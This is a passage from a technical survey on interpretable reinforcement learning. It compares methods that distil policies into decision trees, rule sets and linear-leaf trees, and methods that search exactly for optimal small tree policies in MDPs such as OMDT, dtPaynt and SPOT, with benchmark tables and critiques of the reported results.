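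Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them for safety. A tree with 769 nodes is small enough for such checks but far too large for a person to keep in mind.

VIPER's weights are also only a rough guide to which states matter. Each weight is based on the worst possible mistake in that state. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight, so the tree may use several tests to reproduce the teacher's arbitrary choice between the two good actions. In addition, the Q-values are calculated as if the teacher plays the rest of the run, and a small tree may not play that well. VIPER can therefore miss the best tree of a given size. Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for their weighted version of DAgger, but it requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have.

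### Fitting a decision set

A tree-learning program chooses one test at a time and then works on each branch separately. That doesn't work for a decision set, whose rules have no order and can overlap. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues starts by listing every combination of tests that holds for at least 1% of the data. It then decides which of these conditions to keep and which label to attach to each, so as to maximise a weighted sum of seven scores. The scores favour sets in which:

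- there are few rules;
- the rules contain few tests;
- rules with the same label rarely overlap;
- rules with different labels rarely overlap;
- every label has at least one rule;
- rules rarely cover examples that have a different label;
- as many examples as possible have at least one rule that labels them correctly.

Overlap gets two scores so that the user can penalise contradictions more heavily than duplication.

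Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, but the objective is submodular, meaning that adding a rule to a large set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. Smooth local search uses this property. It adds and removes rules as long as doing so appears to raise the score, and on average it achieves at least about two-fifths of the highest possible score.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because most of the available score is for avoiding overlap and errors, which a set with no rules does perfectly. With 1,000 examples, 100 candidate conditions and equal weights, the empty set gets more than 99.99% of the maximum score. In practice, a lot therefore depends on the weights. Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned them on 5% of the data and rejected settings that gave more than 15 rules or left more than 15% of the examples uncovered.

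On their medical data, this produced 12 rules with an average of 3.2 tests each. CN2, a rule learner from the 1980s, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8 tests. CN2 was somewhat more accurate, scoring 64.8 against 61.2 on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect predictions get 100.

The method was designed for classification, so none of the seven scores includes return. Randle, Luu Nhat and Stern made an early attempt to apply it to policies in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare with Decision Sets*. On a small gridworld solved by value iteration, 500 examples were enough for the decision set to reproduce the optimal policy exactly.

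Their harder test was a simulator of HIV treatment, with six continuous measurements of blood cells and four combinations of two drugs. Rule mining needs categories, so they divided each measurement into 30 bins. With plain copying, no student earned as much reward as the expert policy, not even one that used the same type of model as the expert. With DAgger, a tree of depth 10 roughly matched the expert's reward. A decision set with 30 rules did not, although it earned about 100 times as much as a random policy on average. Students that copied the expert more accurately didn't always earn a higher reward.

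Each of the 30 rules has at most two tests, so they are easy to read one at a time. But when several rules apply, the most accurate one decides, so the set works like a decision list sorted by accuracy, and the reader has to check whether a more accurate rule also applies. The tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, isn't easy to read either. Training with decision sets was also slow, taking about 15 hours for 100 rounds of DAgger.

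### Using ties between actions

A computed policy often chooses arbitrarily among several good actions, and copying its choices exactly can take many rules. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) modified the rule-learning algorithm CN2 to accept any of the good actions.

CN2 finds one rule at a time. It scores a candidate rule by multiplying the share of examples the rule covers by how much more accurate its action is on those examples than on all examples. The modified version attaches a set of acceptable actions to each state and counts a rule as correct if its action is in the set. An action is acceptable if the teacher's probability of choosing it is at least 90% of the probability of its most probable action. This works only if those probabilities reflect how good the actions are. Coppens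 and colleagues chose their teacher's learning algorithm for that reason, though they note that Q-values could replace the probabilities.

Suppose there are ten states. "Up" and "right" are equally good in eight of them, only "right" is good in one, and only "up" is good in the other. The rule "go right" is correct in nine states. Ordinary CN2 needs a single label for each state, so the eight ties have to be broken at random. The rule then looks wrong in about four of the nine states, and CN2 searches for conditions to separate states that don't differ in any way that matters.

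Coppens and colleagues demonstrate this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and a patch of mud near the middle. Ordinary CN2 divides the grid into several sectors. The modified version needs two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules take the agent straight through the mud, where the penalty per step is 10 instead of the usual 1.

A second stage corrects this kind of error. The teacher plays more episodes, and each state where the rules would have acted differently goes into a new training set for the rule responsible. CN2 then searches for more specific versions of that rule. On the grid, this increases the list from two rules to seven and restores optimal play. Unlike DAgger, the procedure collects states only from the teacher's episodes, so it can miss errors in states that only the rules would reach.

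They also tried a version of the game *Super Mario* in which the policy's input is a 10-by-10 area around the character. The first stage produced a list of ten rules, seven of which are for jumping. This list gives a quick impression of the teacher. Jumping is usually a good action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the list scored badly. After refinement, it scored about as well as the neural network over 50 episodes, but it was harder to read. The one refined rule they print has seven tests, including that one square is not a brick and another is not a red coin.

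### Rules that only describe the agent

If the readable rules perform badly, one option is to let the neural network keep choosing the actions and use the rules only to summarise what it does. McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, arguing that when safety matters, readability may not justify a loss in performance.

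The agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and it succeeds 97% of the time. The agent's network takes an image of the whole grid as input, but the rules refer only to six squares in front of the agent, each of which is lava, wall, goal or empty. One set of rules predicts whether the agent will turn or go forward, and another predicts whether a turn will be left or right. Each set is an OR of ANDs, such as "turn if there is lava ahead, or if there is a wall ahead and the left is empty".

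The rules predicted turning with 80% accuracy and the direction of turns with 84%. These averages hide large differences between rules:

| Rule | How often the agent agreed |
|---|---|
| Lava ahead: turn | 99% |
| Wall ahead: turn | 58% |
| Goal on the right: turn right | 100% |
| Wall on the left: turn right | 88% |
| Lava ahead and ahead to the right: turn right | 85% |

A reader who relied on "wall ahead: turn" would be wrong about the agent 42% of the time. Even the best-supported safety rule has exceptions, and the agent sometimes walks into lava. Knowing about these exceptions is still useful. McCarthy and colleagues suggest turning rules such as "lava ahead: turn" into constraints that override the network. They didn't test this, but such a constraint would make the rule hold every time.

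### Exact copies

In control engineering, a policy often comes with a proof, for example that a car will never hit the one in front. The proof doesn't apply to a decision tree that matches the policy only 99% of the time, so *dtControl*, a tool that turns such policies into trees, requires a perfect match.

*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020) uses almost the same algorithm as ordinary tree learning. It picks the test that best separates states with different actions, splits the table and repeats this on each part. Ordinary tree learning stops early so that the tree will generalise to new examples. *dtControl* has the complete table, so there is nothing to generalise to, and it continues until all the states in each leaf have the same action. Anything proved about the table then also holds for the tree, but there is no limit on the tree's size.

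The tree can still be small if the table allows several safe actions in each state. One example is the heating of a building with ten rooms and two heaters. A tree that keeps every safe action has 8,648 decision nodes. Picking one safe action per state in advance reduces this to 2,703. *dtControl* instead chooses actions while building the tree, favouring the safe action most common among the states still to be separated, and produces a tree with three decision nodes. This tree uses the temperatures of only two rooms, so the building needs two sensors instead of ten.

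Choosing freely among a policy's safe actions can give a smaller tree but worse behavior. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2021) describes a cruise control policy whose table has about 300,000 rows. A standard tree for it has 987 nodes, and choosing freely among the safe actions reduces this to three. The three-node tree is safe, but it only ever slows the car down to its minimum speed, and the policy was also supposed to keep the gap to the car in front small. When the researchers supplied tests based on the physics of braking, they got an 11-node tree that keeps every safe action. For goals such as reaching a destination, a free choice can break the guarantee of getting there. If both waiting and moving are allowed in some state, the resulting tree might always wait.

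A small tree for the same cruise control model also helped Ashok and colleagues find a bug in the model. They noticed from the tree that the car braked when the one in front was far away. Comparing the tree with the original policy would not have revealed the bug, because the tree copied that policy exactly and the policy was correct for the flawed model.

*dtControl 2.0* was also tested on 19 standard MDP problems. The solver had already fixed one action per state, so there was no freedom to exploit. Tree sizes varied enormously:

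| Problem | States | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| pacman | 232 | 33 |
| beb | 4,173 | 59 |
| exploding-blocksworld | 76,741 | 1,777 |
| cdrive | 1,921 | 2,401 |
| pnueli-zuck | 303,427 | 150,341 |

In two of the 19 problems, including cdrive, the tree had more nodes than the table had rows. The successor tool by Kinská and colleagues, described earlier, avoids some of this growth by allowing a small loss in performance.

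### Continuous actions

Many control policies output a number, such as how hard to accelerate, instead of choosing from a list. An ordinary decision tree can only approximate such a policy in steps, with a separate leaf for each step. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) puts a linear formula in each leaf instead. Its trees can also test a weighted sum of features, as in "0.6 × position + 0.3 × speed is below 0.5". A tree that tests one feature at a time needs many splits to approximate a sloping boundary like this.

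ORCAID collects examples from the teacher, groups similar states and adds random noise to them, so that the student also learns what to do slightly off the teacher's path. It then builds the tree and merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both about as well as two. The whole procedure runs inside a DAgger loop.

In the Mountain Car problem, a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to build up momentum to get out. ORCAID reduces the teacher to two rules that earn the same return. With position x and velocity v, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 if any of three linear conditions holds, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 otherwise. The rules are short, but they are easier to simulate than to explain because it isn't obvious from the formulas why the car should behave this way.

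Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two older rule-learning methods on nine control tasks, all combined with DAgger. ORCAID kept at least as much of the teacher's return as the alternatives on almost every task, usually with a smaller model. Cubist, one of the older methods, did slightly better on half-cheetah, but the difference was within the margin of error. As in the HIV simulator, a closer copy of the teacher didn't always earn a higher return, because small deviations add up over a run.

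The evidence on readability is more limited. Six language models scored the policies on 15 questions and mostly gave ORCAID's higher scores, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a study with people for future work.

The researchers did use the rules to find a weakness in the teacher, the policy the rules were copied from. Many control tasks are symmetric, so a good response to a pole leaning left should work in mirror image for a pole leaning right. The researchers mirrored ORCAID's rules and let the mirrored versions override the teacher in the mirrored region. On a double-pendulum balancing task, the best of these changes raised the teacher's return by 5%.

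### Weighting examples by their payoff

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea similar to VIPER's to a problem where the return is money. A wind farm sells its power in advance, based on a forecast. If it produces more or less than it sold, it pays or receives an imbalance price, which is known only after each 15-minute period. The controller can adjust output every minute. The teacher is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The data come from a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast.

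The student minimises the squared difference between its actions and the teacher's, with larger weights for examples where the teacher earned more than a simple price rule would have. Bruninx and colleagues use this comparison rather than the raw payoff because in some periods the farm loses money whatever it does. VIPER instead weights examples by how much the choice of action matters in a given state.

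Their main student isn't a set of rules. It is an additive model, which adds up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features, each of which can be drawn as a curve or a heat map. One version contains only effects that an expert could justify. These are the results for a simulated six-month test:

| Controller | Average cost (€ per MW per period) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
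| Price rule | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree, depth 2 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, expert's choice of effects | 0.63 | 80% |
| Same, weighted by payoff | 0.58 | 82% |
| Additive model, all effects | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 93% |

Weighting by payoff cut the remaining cost by almost 8%, although the weighted and unweighted students matched the teacher equally well on the usual measures of fit. This is the effect VIPER's weights were meant to have, but it's small and comes from a single six-month period.

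The trees may be the more interesting result for readers who want rules. The price rule, a common choice in industry, has three lines: produce as much as possible above €230 per megawatt-hour, as little as possible below −€186, and otherwise stick to the schedule. A tree of depth 3, with at most eight leaves, halves the cost that remains under the price rule. The expert's additive model saves a little more but requires the reader to combine one curve and six heat maps. Bruninx and colleagues didn't try weighting the examples for the trees, so the best small tree might come closer to the additive model than the table suggests.

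### Pruning a tree after distillation

Distilled trees are often larger than necessary because tree-learning programs keep adding tests as long as they improve the match with the teacher. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves per tree. Even for the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the tree grew far larger than it needed to be, and pruning cut it to six leaves with no loss in performance.

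They compared three ways of pruning. One limits the depth of the tree, and another removes tests in places where nearly all the examples already agree. The third, which did best on most tasks, looks at how the policy behaves when it runs:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Merge any two leaves that now give the same action under the same test.
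4. Run the smaller tree. If the return has fallen too far, undo the change and try again with half the batch.

In a spacecraft-landing task, the original tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 on average. A pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206.4, which is 87% of the original score with about 3% of the leaves. Scores did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, and an intermediate tree with 121 leaves scored only 136.8. Some of these differences may be noise, because scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165. The tree that scores best in a long sequence may therefore have done so by chance.

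The tree that pruning starts from can also perform quite differently from its teacher. For half-cheetah, the teacher scored 8,898 and the unpruned tree 5,023. In another version of the landing task, however, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and the simpler policy generalised better.

Comparing returns helps avoid deleting a node that is rarely visited but crucial. It can protect such a node only if the situation the node handles comes up during the test runs. If wind blew one player in ten thousand onto the right route of the two-route example, a test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly allow the rule for the right side to be deleted.

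## Can the best small rule-based policy be computed exactly?

Distillation doesn't guarantee that its tree has the highest return of any tree that size, and even VIPER can miss the best one. The alternative is to search without a teacher, looking through all trees up to a given size for the one with the highest return. On small problems, solvers can find this tree and prove that no other tree within the size limit does better.

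### Why fitting a classification tree is easier

When a tree classifies a fixed set of examples, the best label for a leaf is the most common label among the examples that reach it. The labels on the other leaves make no difference, so a program can optimise the branches on either side of a test separately.

In an MDP, the best action in one leaf of a tree depends on the actions in the other leaves. Suppose a tree for the two-route example has one leaf for the start, one for step 1 and one for step 2. The step 2 leaf covers the last move on both routes. Its best action is L if the start leaf sends the player left, and R if the start leaf sends the player right. Changing the action in one leaf changes which states reach the others, so the solver has to evaluate the tree as a whole.

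Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) prove in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* that the problem is NP-hard even when the tree's shape is fixed in advance. Their proof uses a chain of states, each with its own correct action, where any other action ends the run in failure, so a tree that gets through the chain needs a separate leaf for every state. The most useful tests each pick out three states, and the tree can be shallow enough only if some of these triples cover nearly the whole chain without overlapping. Deciding whether such triples exist is a well-known hard problem.

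### Counting visits instead of values

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) turned the search for the best tree into an integer program, the same kind of problem that the hypertension study solved for monotone policies. Their method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), builds on a linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints.

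The textbook linear program for an MDP has one variable per state, the value V(s):

minimise Σ p₀(s) · V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ] for every state s and action a

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The constraints require each state's value to be at least as high as the value of any action available there, and minimising lowers the values of the starting states to their optimal values. This solves an unrestricted MDP, but because the variables represent state values rather than actions, there is no easy way to require the policy to be a small tree.

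Every linear program has a partner called its dual, which has one variable for each constraint of the original and the same optimal value. The dual of this program has a variable x(s, a) for each pair of state and action:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′) for every state s, with no x below 0

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit k steps into the run counts as γ^k. The constraint is a balance equation. The left side is how often the agent acts in state s, and the right side is how often it starts there or arrives from another state.

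In the two-route example, where γ = 1, the equations for the start and the left route are:

x(start, L) + x(start, R) = 1

x(left 1, L) + x(left 1, R) = x(start, L)

x(left 2, L) + x(left 2, R) = x(left 1, R)

The right route has two similar equations, and the return is 10 · x(left 2, L) + 9 · x(right 2, R). Without further restrictions, the best solution plays L, R, L and earns 10. Suppose the policy must choose the same action everywhere. If that action is L, then x(left 1, R) is 0, so the player never reaches the last step and earns nothing. If it is R, the player goes down the right route and earns 9. The program's solution is therefore "always R", which plain copying and DAgger both failed to find.

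### Adding the tree

OMDT fixes the shape of the tree, for example three levels of tests with eight leaves, and lets the solver fill in the tests and actions. It does this with yes-or-no variables, which equal 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- b(m, j) is 1 if node m uses test j. Each node has exactly one test, so these add up to 1 for each node.
- d(s, m) is 1 if state s goes right at node m and 0 if it goes left. A table computed in advance lists which way each test sends each state, so d follows from b.
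- c(t, a) is 1 if leaf t has action a. These add up to 1 for each leaf.
- π(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s. These add up to 1 for each state.

A further constraint has to enforce the rule "if state s ends up in leaf t, and leaf t has action a, then π(s, a) = 1". In a tree of depth 3, this rule has four conditions: three turns and the leaf's action. The linear version is:

(number of conditions that hold) − 3 ≤ π(s, a)

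If all four hold, the left side is 1, so π(s, a) must be 1 too. Otherwise, the left side is 0 or less and the constraint has no effect.

One last constraint connects the tree to the visit counts:

x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a)

If the tree doesn't choose action a in state s, this forces the visit count to 0. If the tree does choose it, the count should be free, so M has to be at least as large as x(s, a) can ever get. Adding up the balance equations for all states shows how large that is:

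Σ x(s, a) = 1 + γ · Σ x(s, a)

The visit counts therefore sum to 1/(1 − γ), so no single count can exceed that. Vos and Verwer set M to this sum, which is 100 for their discount factor of 0.99. A state that always leads back to itself reaches this limit, so no smaller M would work for every MDP.

With a larger M, the solver would also give correct answers, but more slowly. It gets an upper limit on the return by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. With M = 100, setting π(s, a) to just 0.01 allows one full visit. The fractional version can therefore mix actions in ways that no tree could, and a larger M allows more of this mixing.

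The solver closes the gap with branch and bound. It fixes a variable to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, computes a new upper limit on the return for each, and drops any branch whose limit is below the return of a tree it has already found. The user can stop it early and get the best tree so far, along with a limit on how much better any other tree could be. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when that gap is below 0.01%.

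### Thirteen test problems

Vos and Verwer tested trees of depth 3 on 13 MDPs, with three runs on each and a limit of two hours per run. They compared the results with VIPER, which had the same depth limit and a perfect teacher from value iteration. Returns are normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1. A tree can score below 0 because, with so few leaves, it may have to repeat the same bad action in many states.

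| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | Time to proof of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 minutes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7 minutes |
| Frozenlake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| Frozenlake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 98 seconds |
| Frozenlake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | – |
| Inventory | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | – |
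| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | – |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | – |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | – |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | – |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 20 minutes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |

OMDT's tree scored at least 0.92 on eight of the 13 problems, which Vos and Verwer describe as close to optimal. The solver proved optimality on seven. OMDT beat VIPER on eight problems, tied on three and lost on two. After five minutes, OMDT was still behind VIPER on seven problems, but VIPER itself took more than half an hour on eight of the 13.

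The trees are also much smaller than exact copies of the optimal policy. In 3D navigation, a robot crosses a 5×5×5 grid in which each cell may make it disappear. The tree that dtControl built for this problem has 68 tests, while OMDT's has seven and earns the same return.

The eight-leaf tree loses almost nothing on the inventory problem, which is a little surprising because an (s, S) rule orders a different quantity at each stock level below s, while the tree can contain at most eight order sizes. Even a tree with a single test scores 0.99.

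With a proof of optimality, the price of interpretability is an exact figure instead of an estimate that depends on how well the search went. For the four problems below, the solver proved optimality at every depth from 1 to 4, so these are the best scores possible for trees of each depth:

| Depth | Frozenlake 4×4 | Frozenlake 8×8 | 3D navigation | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
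| 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One extra level of depth can greatly improve the best small tree. In 3D navigation, the best tree of depth 2 is barely better than acting at random, while the best tree of depth 3 performs as well as the best policy of any size. A modeller who tried only depths 1 and 2 might wrongly conclude that no small tree performs well.

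### Where copying fails and where the solver does

Frozenlake is a grid with holes in the ice. Because the ice is slippery, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, and otherwise goes to one side or the other. On the 12×12 map, the optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the grid. VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves on that part, but its policy never goes there. On the left, where the agent spends its time, the tree has too few tests left and sends the agent into holes. OMDT's objective doesn't count states that its policy doesn't reach, so OMDT uses all its tests on the states that its policy does reach.

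VIPER collects states from its own students, but it also keeps the examples from the teacher's run, which continue to shape the tree. Allowing a larger tree didn't help VIPER, which scored 0.30 at depth 2 and 0.19 at depths 3 and 4, while OMDT's score rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and then 0.81. Ross and colleagues' guarantees for DAgger are of little use here because they depend on the student's error rate, which stays high if the student is too small to reproduce the teacher's decisions.

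VIPER fails on XOR for a different reason than on Frozenlake. The states in XOR are random points in a square. One action is right in two diagonally opposite quarters, and the other action is right in the remaining two. Every action leads to a random new state, so the agent's choices don't affect what comes next, and every mistake loses the same amount of reward. This makes XOR a classification problem, and a tree with only three tests could copy the teacher perfectly. VIPER doesn't find that tree because CART, the program it uses to fit trees, chooses one test at a time. The correct first test cuts the square in half, but each half still has an even mix of the two actions, so the test looks useless. VIPER could probably solve XOR if it used a program for optimal classification trees instead, but that wouldn't fix its problem on Frozenlake.

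The solver did poorly on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where the integer program has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, compared with 328 and 735 for the smallest Frozenlake. After two hours, OMDT's depth-3 trees averaged 0.43, while VIPER reached 0.80 in 21 seconds. OMDT's search must have been far from finished, because its depth-2 trees scored 0.61 and a depth-3 tree can do anything a depth-2 tree can. At depth 4, where the search is harder still, VIPER scored higher than OMDT on three of the 13 problems.

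### Searching whole families of trees

OMDT's integer program grows with the number of states, and solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid a single large program. Their tool, dtPaynt, alternates between an ordinary MDP solver and a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist:

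1. Take a family of trees, at first all trees of a given shape. In each state, allow every action that at least one tree in the family would choose there.
2. Solve the resulting MDP. Its value is an upper limit for the family, because each state can now follow a different tree.
3. If the limit is no higher than the return of the best tree so far, discard the family.
4. Otherwise, use the constraint solver to check whether a single tree in the family produces this policy. If one does, it is the best in the family, so record it and move on.
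5. If none does, split the family in two and repeat the process on each half.

Suppose the two-route player must use the same action in every state. The family then contains only "always L" and "always R". Together they allow both actions in every state, so the upper limit is 10, the value of the best policy that can choose either action in each state. That policy uses both actions, so it is outside the family, and dtPaynt splits the family in two. "Always L" earns 0 and "always R" earns 9, so the search ends with "always R" as the best policy.

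How dtPaynt splits a family of trees matters a lot when the trees are larger. When no tree in the family fits the policy, the constraint solver returns a small set of states, often just two, where no single tree can match all the policy's actions. dtPaynt then looks for two trees that differ in only one test or action and between them choose the policy's action in each of those states, and it splits the family on that difference. It also searches smaller depths first, because finding a good small tree lets it discard more families later.

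Given enough time, this provably finds the best tree of the chosen depth. In one example, a robot finds its way out of a small maze in which each move has a 10% chance of going wrong. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps on average.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with OMDT on 21 models at eight depths each, with a 20-minute limit per run. On the ten smaller models, the two tools found trees of similar quality, with OMDT slightly better on two. On the eleven larger models, OMDT did not do better at any depth. On three of these, dtPaynt got within 1% of the unrestricted optimum, while OMDT barely improved on a tree with no tests. Both tools ran out of time in most runs, so the comparison mostly shows which one finds good trees faster, not which one can prove them optimal.

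dtPaynt can choose among all policies, including optimal ones that fit a small tree, whereas dtControl reproduces one given policy. For a model of a consensus protocol, in which several processes must agree on a value, dtPaynt found a tree with ten tests and a normalised return of 0.93. dtControl's tree for the optimal policy was about 38 times as large. On a few problems, dtPaynt found no good tree. Its best tree for one maze scored only 0.76, though dtControl's was 25 times as large.

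The tool can also shrink an existing tree by replacing one branch at a time with the best smaller branch it can find. For a 1.5-million-state model of a network protocol, this cut dtControl's tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour, with a loss of less than 1%. Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues (2025), in *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*, developed this into a method that alternates between learning a tree and shrinking parts of it. It handles much larger MDPs than the exact methods can but, unlike them, does not guarantee that the final tree is the best one.

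### Improving the tree one step at a time

*SPOT* keeps integer programming but separates the tree from the dynamics of the MDP. It works in rounds:

1. Compute every state's value under the current tree.
2. Find the tree that maximises Σ w(s) · Q(s, a), where a is the new tree's action in state s, Q is the Q-value under the current tree, and w(s) is a weight.
3. Make this the current tree and repeat.

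SPOT returns the best tree found in any round. Within a round, the Q-values are fixed, so each state has a known payoff for each action and no state affects another. This makes the problem much like fitting a classification tree.

It also makes branch and bound faster. A standard solver may have to branch on variables for every state. SPOT branches only on the variables that describe the tree (which nodes have tests, what they test, and the action in each leaf), because these determine which leaf each state reaches. To get an upper limit, SPOT lets each state use whichever tree still under consideration is best for it. This only requires listing the leaves that the state could reach, and can be done for many states in parallel. For firewire, a model of a protocol for connecting devices, a single round took a standard solver more than three hours, while SPOT took 16 seconds on ten processor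 cores.

The catch is that a series of optimal rounds doesn't necessarily lead to the optimal tree. Suppose that the tree for the two-route example may have only one test and that all the weights are 1. Starting from "always R", the rounds go like this:

| Round | Tree | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always R | 9 |
| 1 | if side is left, L; else R | 9 |
| 2 | if step is 2, L; else R | 0 |
| 3 | if step is 1, R; else L | 10 |

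In round 2, the new tree corrects the action at step 1 on the left, which adds 10 to the sum, but chooses the wrong action at the last step on the right, which subtracts 9. The sum goes up by 1, but the player is on the right-hand route, so the return drops from 9 to 0. Round 3 happens to find the best tree with one test.

Weighting states by how often the current tree visits them would prevent the drop in round 2, but the return would stay at 9. Under "always R", the states on the left route would have a weight of 0, so the algorithm would never learn which actions to take there.

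SPOT's convergence result reflects both problems. It guarantees that the method reaches the optimal policy if trees of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy and every state has a positive weight. The proof also requires the improved policy in each round to fit into the tree. The result therefore doesn't apply when the size limit rules out an optimal policy, which is when a modeller most needs to know the best tree.

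The experiments also depart from the theory by setting all weights to 1, adjusting only a random selection of about half the tree's parameters in each round, and stopping each round after five minutes whether or not it had found the best tree. These are the normalised returns after an hour for trees of depth 3. The warm start is a tree that OMDT found in five minutes.

| Problem | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT with warm start | Reported gain with warm start |
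|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer network 1 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.939 | −0.2% |
| Computer network 2 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 | +4.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | −1.014 | −1.008 | −1.016 | −0.1% |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 | −19.7% |
| csma_2_2 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | +506% |
| csma_2_4 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.0001 | +101% |
| firewire | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 | +1,202% |
| wlan0 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0% |
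| wlan1 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 | +1.0% |

*SPOT* claims that its warm-started version consistently outperforms OMDT. In the table, that version wins five times, ties once and loses three times, including by almost 20% on tiger and antelope. The percentages are also misleading when OMDT's score is close to zero. The 506% gain on csma_2_2 is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, and both trees are about as good as acting at random. Small trees may still be able to do well on such problems. dtPaynt got within 1% of the optimum on a model of the same network protocol, although it could use trees of up to depth 8.

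The score on firewire showed a real improvement, from 0.05 to 0.64. At depth 3, this improvement depended on a warm start, since SPOT alone scored −0.01. At depth 4, SPOT reached 0.64 without one, while OMDT stayed at −0.01.

The tic-tac-toe scores in *SPOT* don't match those of Vos and Verwer, who reported 0.43 for OMDT after two hours and −0.06 after five minutes. *SPOT* reports about −1.01 for the same method after an hour, which is as far below a random player's score as a perfect player's is above it. On tiger and antelope, *SPOT* gives OMDT a higher score than Vos and Verwer did, 0.81 compared with 0.52, although they ran it for twice as long. The two papers probably differ in how they set up the problems or normalised the scores, so it isn't safe to compare numbers between them. *SPOT* also doesn't include VIPER, which did better than OMDT on tic-tac-toe in Vos and Verwer's tests.

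### A guaranteed return without a guaranteed size

The exact methods fix the tree's size and maximize return. dtControl2+ε, by Kinská and colleagues, instead lets the user choose how much return to give up, ε, and looks for a small tree within that margin. Finding the smallest tree is again too hard, so the tool builds a small one with heuristics and then computes its exact value. If the loss is greater than ε, it tries again with less aggressive heuristics.

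Part of the reduction in tree size comes from ignoring states in which the choice hardly matters. If the best and worst possible play from a state onwards differ in value by less than ε, the tree needn't handle that state correctly. The tool then prunes the tree by trying to replace each test at the bottom with a single action, computing the value of every resulting tree, and keeping the change that worsens the value least. Unlike the test runs in Ringer and Tokic's pruning method, this computation covers all possible runs, so it gives rare events, such as a gust of wind that occurs once in ten thousand runs, the correct weight.

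Kinská and colleagues compared their own tool with dtPaynt on 38 benchmark problems, most with 40,000 to 500,000 states. dtPaynt solved only 15 of the problems within 20 minutes, and for nine of those its trees were larger than their tool's. With ε = 0.01, their tool produced trees with at most 15 nodes for 30 of the 38 problems.

Eighteen of those trees have just one node, which means "always take this action, or a random one if it isn't available". Their small size is due as much to the benchmarks as to the tool. In the pnueli-zuck problem, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the goal is to get one of them to a certain stage. The exact tree has more than 150,000 nodes, too many for a reader to notice that a single rule achieves the goal with probability 1: whenever that process is in state 1, move it to state 2, and otherwise choose at random.

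A model of two stations that share a network cable is more informative. dtControl's tree for it has 125 nodes, but allowing a loss of one millionth reduces the tree to five. When station 1 is idle or transmitting, the smaller tree lets it finish, or deals with the collision if there is one. In all other cases, it lets station 2 go.

### The model has to be known

OMDT, SPOT, dtPaynt and dtControl2+ε all need the complete MDP, with every state, transition probability and reward. This is realistic for a communication protocol or a board game. In medicine, a proof of optimality would apply only to a model estimated from data, as in the ventilator study. VIPER needs only a simulator and a good teacher policy.

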